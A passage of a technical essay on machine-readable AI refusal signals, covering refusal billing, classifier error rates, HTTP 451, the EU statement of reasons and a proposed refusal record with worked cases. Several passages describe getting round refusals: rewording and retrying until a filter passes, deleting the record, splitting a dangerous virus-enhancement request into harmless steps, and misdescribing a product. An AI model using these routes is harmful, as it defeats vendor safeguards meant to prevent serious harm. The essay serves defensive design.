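| One request late in a long agent job | 100,000 | $1, or about $0.10 if the text is cached |

An honest agent could pay 20 to 200 times as much for one refusal as someone who sends short tests, because the charge depends on the length of the request, which is not evidence of the sender's intent. The charge also does little against a company that copies a model successfully, since that company already pays for the answers it receives.

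The charge also doesn't match the level of danger. Cyber refusals before any output are free, although Anthropic cites large-scale cyberattacks as one of its main reasons for restricting Fable 5. The company tells users to expect "high fallback rates" even for routine security work, so charging for these refusals would affect many innocent users. But because they are free, a person can test the cyber filter while using up only their rate limit.

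### How often safety classifiers are wrong

The case for charging depends on the false-positive rate, which Anthropic doesn't publish for the three billed categories. Its developer documentation refers to low volumes of false positives, while its help page refers to the lowest rates. A category that few people use could have few false positives and still be wrong much of the time, and "lowest" only ranks the categories against one another.

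Anthropic has published refusal figures for earlier classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters trained on a written list of permitted and forbidden content, aimed at weapons-related science. Adding them raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. A later version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

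Both figures include correct refusals. Since almost all ordinary traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%, or 5 wrong refusals in 10,000 requests. That limit may not hold for Fable 5, whose filters cover more subjects and are, in Anthropic's words, "intentionally broad".

As with the text detectors' flags, most refusals can be mistakes even at a rate this low. Take 100,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and a classifier that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest:

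- correct refusals: 10
- wrong refusals: 99,990 × 0.0005 ≈ 50

About five in six refusals would go to honest users. This favours giving reasons, because most readers would have a legitimate use for them, but it also means that honest users would pay most of any charge for refusals. If one attacker sends thousands of tests, most refusals go to the attacker instead. Anthropic may see this pattern in the billed categories, and a published breakdown would help developers judge whether the charge is fair.

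The false-positive count also depends on what Anthropic treats as a mistake. Fable 5's safeguards are designed to block a large fraction of the biology questions that Anthropic considers dual-use (useful for both research and harm), including questions about virology, toxicology and drug design. Anthropic advises against using the model for professional biology research. If the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's question about how a study grew its virus samples, it may be working as Anthropic intended, even though the researcher sees an error. A low false-positive rate for `"bio"` can therefore coexist with many refusals of legitimate work.

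Developers can collect some evidence themselves. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* advises them to log blocked requests and look for patterns in the false positives. This is much easier when each refusal includes a category, because a team can then see, for example, that 40 of its 50 refusals concern reasoning fields.

### Admitting a refusal without giving the reason

Both companies also publish guidelines on how the model itself should decline. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to explain briefly why it can't answer in full and then help as far as it safely can. If the user has stated an illicit purpose, the model should simply refuse. So the amount of explanation depends on what the conversation reveals about the user, which a fixed category can't take into account.

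The Model Spec also deals with cases where refusing reveals information. In one of its examples, the model has a confidential instruction never to use the word "delve". If a user asks whether the instructions contain that word, the model can safely decline, because it would decline whether or not they did. With other questions, declining a correct guess confirms it if the model would have answered a wrong guess normally. OpenAI notes that each refusal reveals only "a single bit", but a persistent user can combine the information from many refusals.

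In the rare cases where a refusal would itself reveal the information being withheld, OpenAI prefers that the model answer as if it didn't know. For example, if a user seeks confirmation that certain ingredients make a chemical weapon, the model should reply that it isn't aware of such a use, because refusing would confirm it. OpenAI treats this as a last resort. It ranks the possible responses, from best to worst, as a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing confidential information.

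This limits what any machine-readable signal can report, because a field that recorded the hidden refusal would give the user the same confirmation as a refusal in words. As long as OpenAI keeps this rule, a log of refusal signals will omit some requests that the model deliberately didn't answer.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, states that Claude doesn't have to share its reasons for declining all or part of a task, but should make clear that it isn't helping. It rules out giving a deliberately worse answer while implying that it is Claude's best. Companies that build on Claude can restrict what it does for their users, but by default Claude should still tell those users what it can't help with, "even if it can't say why", so that they can look for help elsewhere.

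Fable 5's hidden safeguard is hard to reconcile with this. The constitution applies to Claude's own conduct, so Anthropic could argue that it doesn't cover a safeguard imposed on the model. Either way, users got a weaker answer with no sign that anything had limited it.

OpenAI's principles have a similar gap. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that people need to understand "how and why AI is treating them the way it is" so that they can question it. It also says that the Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product, which includes monitoring and policy enforcement. The guideline to explain refusals briefly therefore covers refusals the model writes but not a `content_filter` result or a `cyber_policy` error, although the user may need an explanation just as much in those cases.

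### HTTP 451 and the EU's statement of reasons

Websites and online platforms had to decide how much to disclose about blocked content before AI vendors did. Two texts from that period take different approaches.

Bray (2016), in *An HTTP Status Code to Report Legal Obstacles*, defined status 451 for the IETF. A server returns it when a legal demand prevents it from providing a page. The number refers to Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451*, in which firemen burn books. The response should include a link that identifies whoever is carrying out the block:

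```http
HTTP/1.1 451 Unavailable For Legal Reasons
Link: <https://provider.example/legal>; rel="blocked-by"
```

Software can read the link, which names the party that implements the block, such as an internet provider, and not the court or government that ordered it. The text of the page should tell readers who made the demand, under which law, and which people and material the order covers.

Naming the party responsible for a refusal would have let the museum tell whether its own guardrail or the model vendor's filter was refusing its propaganda leaflets. It is probably also the least risky thing a refusal could disclose, since knowing that Anthropic rather than Amazon declined a request doesn't help an attacker get past Anthropic's classifier.

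HTTP 451 wouldn't suit most AI refusals, because they rest on a vendor's policy, not a legal demand. According to the standard, some authorities may also forbid a server to disclose a demand, so the absence of a 451 doesn't show that nobody has restricted the page.

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, goes much further. Under Article 17, a company that hosts users' content must send a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts that content, or suspends the user's account, because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. The statement has to cover:

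- what the company restricted, and where relevant for how long and in which countries
- the facts it relied on
- whether it used automated means
- the law or contract term it applied, with an explanation
- how the user can contest the decision

The explanation must be as precise as reasonably possible and allow the user to appeal effectively. But the Act makes an exception for spam (deceptive commercial content sent in high volume). Its drafters evidently accepted that people who abuse a system in bulk don't deserve a detailed account of each decision. Anthropic's reason for charging for refused requests is similar, although the EU's exception withholds an explanation instead of imposing a charge.

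Online platforms, apart from small ones, must also send their statements to a public database run by the European Commission, in machine-readable form and without personal data. Researchers can then compare how often platforms cite a given ground. The Act separately requires companies to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Developers would need similar figures to check whether Anthropic's billed categories have few false positives.

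The Act probably doesn't cover an ordinary API refusal, since it concerns content that a company hosts for its users and not answers that a model declines to write. Compared with what Anthropic returned in November 2026, the two texts look like this:

| | HTTP 451 | EU statement of reasons | Anthropic's classifier refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who blocked it | Yes, in a link | Yes, the company that sends it | Only by implication |
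| The rule | In text for people | The law or contract term, explained | A policy area or null |
| Whether software decided | No | Yes | By implication, always a classifier |
| How to contest it | No | Yes | Not in the response |
| Public record | No | Yes, for larger platforms | No |

A link to an appeal form and a quarterly count of refusals by category reveal nothing about the filter that could help an attacker. Anthropic could add both without deciding how precise the stated reason for a refusal should be.

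### Separate reasons for developers and end users

A provider could also give a specific reason to the developer who holds the account and a general one to the end user or the next agent in the chain. In the login-form example, the orchestrator might receive a notice that Anthropic's classifier declined a security request and that a person should look at it. The developer could then look up the refusal by its request identifier and find the cause, a passage in an old bug report.

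The main argument for giving developers more detail than their users is accountability. The provider knows who the developer is, or at least who pays, and can withdraw access if the developer misuses the detail. It usually can't do that with the developer's users. The EU statement of reasons doesn't make this distinction because the affected user is the account holder.

Agents strengthen the case for disclosing less. If a refusal identifies the exact sentence that caused it, a capable model acting as orchestrator may rewrite that sentence and retry until something works. Models are good at fixing errors, and the refusal looks like one, so even without bad intent the result would be an automated search for a way around the filter. A person who reads the same detail can ask whether the request should go ahead at all.

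OpenAI already sends safety alerts to the developer's server through a separate channel. It could include a fuller reason for a refusal there without changing what an agent receives.

Showing the detailed reason to developers but not to end users doesn't keep it from attackers who are developers. The fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's report on distillation, for example, would presumably qualify for it. Providers could reserve it for customers who have proved their identity, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for access to security work, but this would leave out most small developers. The split also makes no difference for a programmer working alone, who is both the developer and the end user.

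Giving end users only a general reason can also leave them worse off. If OpenAI blocks a student's identifier after a misread question, the student has the most reason to contest the decision but would be told the least about it. They would depend on the developer, who may prefer to drop one user rather than argue with OpenAI. A general reason should therefore tell end users at least that the request was declined, who declined it and where to complain.

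Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep the request and can't look up its details later, so it would have to send the detailed reason with the refusal itself. The developer's software would then have to store the reason and remove it before passing the result to another agent. Some developers would forget to do this, and the reason would reach agents and users who weren't meant to see it.

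## A refusal record built field by field

After a refusal, an orchestrator needs a record of who declined the request, whether another model may try it, and what the agent had already done. No vendor's response contains all of this. Several drafts published in 2026 cover parts of it.

### Published proposals

These are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF. They expire after six months, and publication doesn't mean that the IETF endorses them.

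Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, comes closest to a refusal signal. An AI provider would sign a record of each request before any safety check starts, and later a second record of the outcome, which is a refusal, an answer or a system error. Both go into a log kept by a third party, so an auditor can spot a request that has no outcome. Kamimura's sample refusal looks like this, with the time, names and identifiers left out:

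```json
{
  "event-type": "DENY",
  "risk-category": "NCII_RISK",
  "risk-score": 0.94,
  "refusal-reason": "Content policy violation detected"
}
```

The category stands for non-consensual intimate imagery. Separating refusals from errors would have helped the vaccine team, whose orchestrator received a refusal as a failed tool call. But the record is meant for an auditor to read later, and it has no fields for whether the program may retry, where to appeal or when the refusal expires. The sample categories mostly suit image generators, so Anthropic's `"cyber"` and `"bio"` would probably both become "OTHER". As of October 2026, Kamimura knew of no implementation outside the organisation behind the draft.

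*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) covers what an agent does. Before an agent pays an invoice, for example, the software that would make the payment asks a decision service. The service returns a verdict such as "permit", "deny" or "propose" (a person must approve first), with exactly one reason code. An approval has a deadline and can be used only once. If a permit carries a condition the software doesn't recognize, the software must not act. Saha concedes that no message can constrain code that "has decided to ignore it".

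Other drafts cover signed records and denial codes. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) defines signed reports of test attacks on a system that controls agents, including the exact error the system returned to each attack. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines a signed receipt for each decision about whether a program may use a tool. *Agent Delegation Receipts* (Nelson, 2026) proposes a registry of denial codes for agents that act on somebody's behalf.

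Neither Kamimura's nor Saha's draft has a field specifying which other model may answer a declined request, so an orchestrator would still have to guess.

### The fields

The candidate record below is an original construction. It isn't a standard, and no vendor returns it.

| Field | Allowed values | Who supplies it today |
|---|---|---|
| `decision` | "declined", "partly_declined", "held" | Vendors, except for many refusals that the model writes |
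| `decided_by` | "model", "vendor_classifier", "customer_filter" or "account_enforcement", plus the party that can change the rule | Bedrock in part, other vendors mostly by implication |
| `ground` | "law", "severe_harm", "policy", "commercial", "model_capability", "unstated" | No vendor directly |
| `category` | The vendor's own value, with the vendor's name in front | Anthropic, and cloud filters in some responses |
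| `scope` | "model", "vendor", "any", "unstated" | No vendor |
| `retry` | "on_target", "after_change", "after_review" or "never", plus a list of permitted targets | Anthropic in part, through its directory of models |
| `progress` | For partial output, "none", "discard" or "continued"; for each tool action, "done", "not_run" or "unknown" | The agent's own software |
| `request_id` | An identifier | Anthropic and OpenAI |
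| `appeal` | "support", "access_programme", "none" | Vendors' documentation |
| `expires` | A time, or null | Vendors' documentation, for some account blocks |
| `proof` | A digital signature, or null | No vendor, for refusals |

The `decision` field distinguishes a refusal from a crash or a finished answer. Its value is "partly_declined" when the answer leaves something out and "held" when the request is waiting for a check or for a person. The program needs this field even though the record exists only when something was left undone, because the field shows whether there is a usable answer beside the record.

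`decided_by` shows whom to ask for a change, which is useful when several layers can refuse. On a direct call to one vendor, the answer may be obvious, which is a reason to leave the field out. *RuntimeTickets* (2026), a study of security rules for agents' skills, describes a gate that checked each action. The gate recorded the same raw reason whether the host system had never allowed the action or a narrower permission for the task had left it out, so the researchers had to recompute which layer had refused.

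`ground` lets a customer judge how much weight to give a refusal. But a classifier mostly detects a subject, so a vendor may not know the ground of a particular refusal, or may overstate it. `category` helps people find patterns, such as a prompt that keeps triggering the reasoning filter. Vendors' categories don't match, so a gateway that merged them would lose information. It should copy the vendor's value unchanged.

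`scope` specifies where the refusing party wants the refusal to apply. "vendor" covers that company's models, and "any" covers every system the receiver might use. A customer's own filter would normally use "any". That value would have stopped the museum's program from sending leaflets to a model without the museum's guardrail. "model" covers the refusing model and any other that is as capable in the refused area. A program can't judge capability, so it should use the vendor's permitted targets and ask a person before trying anything else. The main objection to `scope` is that a vendor has no authority over its competitors, so "any" is only a request.

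The `retry` field specifies what a program may do within that scope. "on_target" allows it to resend the request unchanged to a listed model. "after_change" requires an edit first, and "after_review" requires a person's approval. Listing the permitted targets in the response, rather than in the vendor's documentation, keeps the list current when the targets change.

When a model receives the refusal, the wording matters too. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) asked agents questions that a search index couldn't answer and let the search tool refuse to return results. On one of the two question sets, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to guess in 16% of cases with the ordinary tool. The rate rose to 25% when the tool returned only a code, 34% when it added an explanation, and 70% when it also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown".

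Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly ignored the tool's refusal and answered from memory. An instruction in the system prompt worked better, raising the share of questions they declined from about 1% to 17%. These figures come from failed searches, where answering from memory can be legitimate, so they may not carry over to policy refusals. They do suggest that software should turn the retry rule into a plain instruction before a model reads it, and that developers should put the same rule in the system prompt.

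`progress` shows what has already happened. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) gives testable rules for the software that runs agents. After a refusal, that software must not start any remaining tool calls from the refused reply, and must tell the model which calls ran. The value "unknown" is for an action that started but whose result never arrived. Saha's draft forbids repeating such an action unless the software can establish that it had no effect. The vendor usually can't fill in `progress`, because the customer's software runs the tools. That is a reason to keep this information in local logs instead, but an orchestrator often can't read a subagent's log.

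`request_id` lets a developer or the vendor's support staff find the request, and it takes almost no work to include. `appeal` can help the end users of somebody else's application, who have little reason to read the model vendor's documentation. `expires` matters mostly for account blocks such as OpenAI's seven-day withdrawal of access, since a scheduled job could wait for the date instead of failing every hour. For an ordinary classifier refusal, `expires` would usually be null, because the vendor doesn't know when it will next change the filter.

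`proof` is a signature made with the vendor's private key. Anyone with the public key can check it. OpenAI already signs the webhooks that announce its safety alerts. On a direct encrypted connection, a signature adds little because the connection already confirms who replied. If the reply passes through a gateway, the signature would show that nobody had altered the vendor's fields. It would also expose a fake record planted in a web page to halt an agent. The signature has to leave out `progress` because the customer's software adds that field later. A valid signature doesn't show that the refusal was correct or that the gateway passed on every refusal.

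### The minimum set

A field belongs in the minimum set if, without it, a program designed to comply could act incorrectly or people couldn't trace the refusal. Six fields meet that test: `decision`, `decided_by`, `scope`, `retry`, `progress` and `request_id`.

The other five fields help people understand, contest or verify a refusal, but they rarely change what the program should do next. The one exception is that a vendor setting `scope` to "any" must also give a `ground`. Otherwise it could claim the widest scope for a commercial restriction without disclosing that the restriction is commercial.

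The weak point of the minimum set is `scope`, which no vendor supplies. A developer who builds the record from today's signals would have to write "unstated", and the program should then ask a person before it sends the request to another vendor. The program should also stop if it finds an unfamiliar value in `decision`, `scope` or `retry`, but it can ignore an unfamiliar extra field. Saha's draft similarly distinguishes new fields from new verdicts.

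### An authorised penetration tester

The three examples use Anthropic's models and categories, but the values for `ground`, `scope` and `appeal` are invented.

A retailer hires a penetration tester to attack its test server. The tester's agent scans the server for open ports, then asks Claude Fable 5 for code that exploits a known flaw. A classifier stops the answer partway:

```json
{
  "decision": "declined",
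  "decided_by": { "type": "vendor_classifier", "party": "anthropic" },
  "ground": "model_capability",
  "category": "anthropic/cyber",
  "scope": "model",
  "retry": {
    "rule": "on_target",
    "targets": ["claude-opus-5", "claude-opus-4-8"]
  },
  "progress": {
    "partial_output": "discard",
    "actions": [
      { "tool": "port_scan", "state": "done" },
      { "tool": "run_exploit", "state": "not_run" }
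    ]
  },
  "request_id": "req_001",
  "appeal": "access_programme",
  "expires": null,
  "proof": { "key": "anthropic-1", "signature": "..." }
}
```

A receiver that follows the record discards the fragment, keeps the scan results and sends the request to Opus 5, then to Opus 4.8 if Opus 5 declines. It reports the switch to the tester. If both models decline, the tester can apply to Anthropic's verification programme.

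A receiver that ignores the record might resend the request to Fable 5 a few times and then mark the test as finished. The retailer would believe somebody had checked the flaw.

A receiver can get around the refusal by sending the request to another vendor. That does little harm here, since the retailer agreed to the attack. But somebody attacking the same server without permission would get an identical record, because Anthropic doesn't know what the retailer agreed to.

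### A dangerous biology request

A user asks an agent to plan experiments that would make a virus spread more easily between people. The agent searches the literature, and the classifier declines the next request before any output:

```json
{
  "decision": "declined",
  "decided_by": { "type": "vendor_classifier", "party": "anthropic" },
  "ground": "severe_harm",
  "category": "anthropic/bio",
  "scope": "any",
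  "retry": { "rule": "after_review", "targets": [] },
  "progress": {
    "partial_output": "none",
    "actions": [{ "tool": "literature_search", "state": "done" }]
  },
  "request_id": "req_002",
  "appeal": "support",
  "expires": null,
  "proof": { "key": "anthropic-1", "signature": "..." }
}
```

A receiver that follows the refusal record stops the subtask at every vendor and passes it to a person. This helps only if that person isn't the user who made the request. At a university, the reviewer could be the biosafety officer, but whoever runs the agents has to arrange that in advance.

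An orchestrator that ignores the record may respond to a refusal by sending the request to the next vendor within a second. The record can still help if the company's gateway reads `scope` and blocks the request in code.

A receiver that is trying to get the plan can delete the record, reword the request and split it into steps that look harmless. The signature doesn't prevent this, because the next vendor doesn't expect a new request to come with a refusal attached. Whether the attempt succeeds depends on that vendor's own safeguards. `request_id` might help an investigator afterwards.

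If the vendor marked every biology refusal "severe_harm" and "any", the vaccine team would need a reviewer's approval for ordinary summaries.

### A machine-learning task under a commercial restriction

An engineer asks an agent to write training code for a small language model, which her company plans to sell as an assistant. The agent creates a configuration file, and then the classifier declines:

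```json
{
  "decision": "declined",
  "decided_by": { "type": "vendor_classifier", "party": "anthropic" },
  "ground": "commercial",
  "category": "anthropic/frontier_llm",
  "scope": "vendor",
  "retry": { "rule": "never", "targets": [] },
  "progress": {
    "partial_output": "none",
    "actions": [{ "tool": "write_file", "state": "done" }]
  },
  "request_id": "req_003",
  "appeal": "support",
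  "expires": null,
  "proof": { "key": "anthropic-1", "signature": "..." }
}
```

The value "never" is based on a strict reading of the restriction. A vendor that allowed a fallback, as Anthropic did in June 2026, would use "on_target" and list the permitted model.

A receiver that obeys the record stops using Claude for the subtask. It can send the subtask to another vendor without asking anyone, because the record's scope covers only Anthropic, but it should still tell the engineer, since the other vendor may have similar terms.

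A client that ignores the refusal record may resend the request to Fable 5 and pay for each refusal, or it may treat every refusal as a safety matter and abandon work that only one company objects to.

Going to a competitor isn't evasion here. A receiver determined to use Claude could describe the product as a classroom exercise, and nothing in the record would reveal the lie.

### Which fields change the outcome

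Suppose a receiver tries to follow the record, but one field is missing:

| Missing field | Penetration test | Biology request | Machine-learning task |
|---|---|---|---|
| `decision` | May count the test as done | May report an empty plan | May report that the code is finished |
| `decided_by` | May look for a filter of its own to loosen | May send the review to the wrong people | May look for a filter of its own to loosen |
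| `scope` | Little change, since the targets are listed | May try another vendor without a review | May stop for no reason |
| `retry` | May stop although Opus 5 could answer | May never ask a reviewer | May try another Claude model |
| `progress` | May scan the server again | May repeat the search | May overwrite the file |
| Any other field | No change to the next step | No change to the next step | No change to the next step |

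The fields don't affect a receiver that never reads them, and a receiver trying to get around the refusal can delete them. Stopping either one requires a control outside the record, such as the gateway's block or the next vendor's classifier.

### A checklist for testing an implementation

Joshi tests refusals by replacing the vendor with a script that returns them on demand. Using this method, Joshi found that one route in his own application reported a refusal as an empty response and asked the model again. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation also gave a test string that triggers a real refusal. Developers should check that it still works on the model they use.

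1. Return a refusal with status 200 and an empty answer, once directly and once in a batch. The program must not count either as a success.
2. Return an apology as ordinary text with a normal stop reason. The program should check it more closely before marking the task done.
3. Stop a streamed answer halfway through a tool call. The fragment should disappear from the screen, and the call must not run.
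4. Let one tool finish and then refuse. The next agent should learn that the tool ran and should not run it again.
5. Send a record with every field filled in through each gateway, subagent and protocol. No field should be missing or altered at the far end.
6. Trigger refusals inside a subagent, an error handler and a background job. Anthropic warns that fallback needs its own configuration on each of these paths.
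7. Count the requests that follow one refusal. Retries in different layers should not multiply.
8. Let a fallback model take over partway through an answer, then continue the conversation. Anthropic's API can reject the next request if the program has removed or moved the block that marks the switch.
9. Offer a permitted target and an unlisted model. Only the permitted one should receive the request without a person's approval.
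10. Put an unfamiliar value in `retry`. The program should stop and show it to a person.
11. Plant a fake refusal record in a web page that the agent reads. The agent should carry on with its task.
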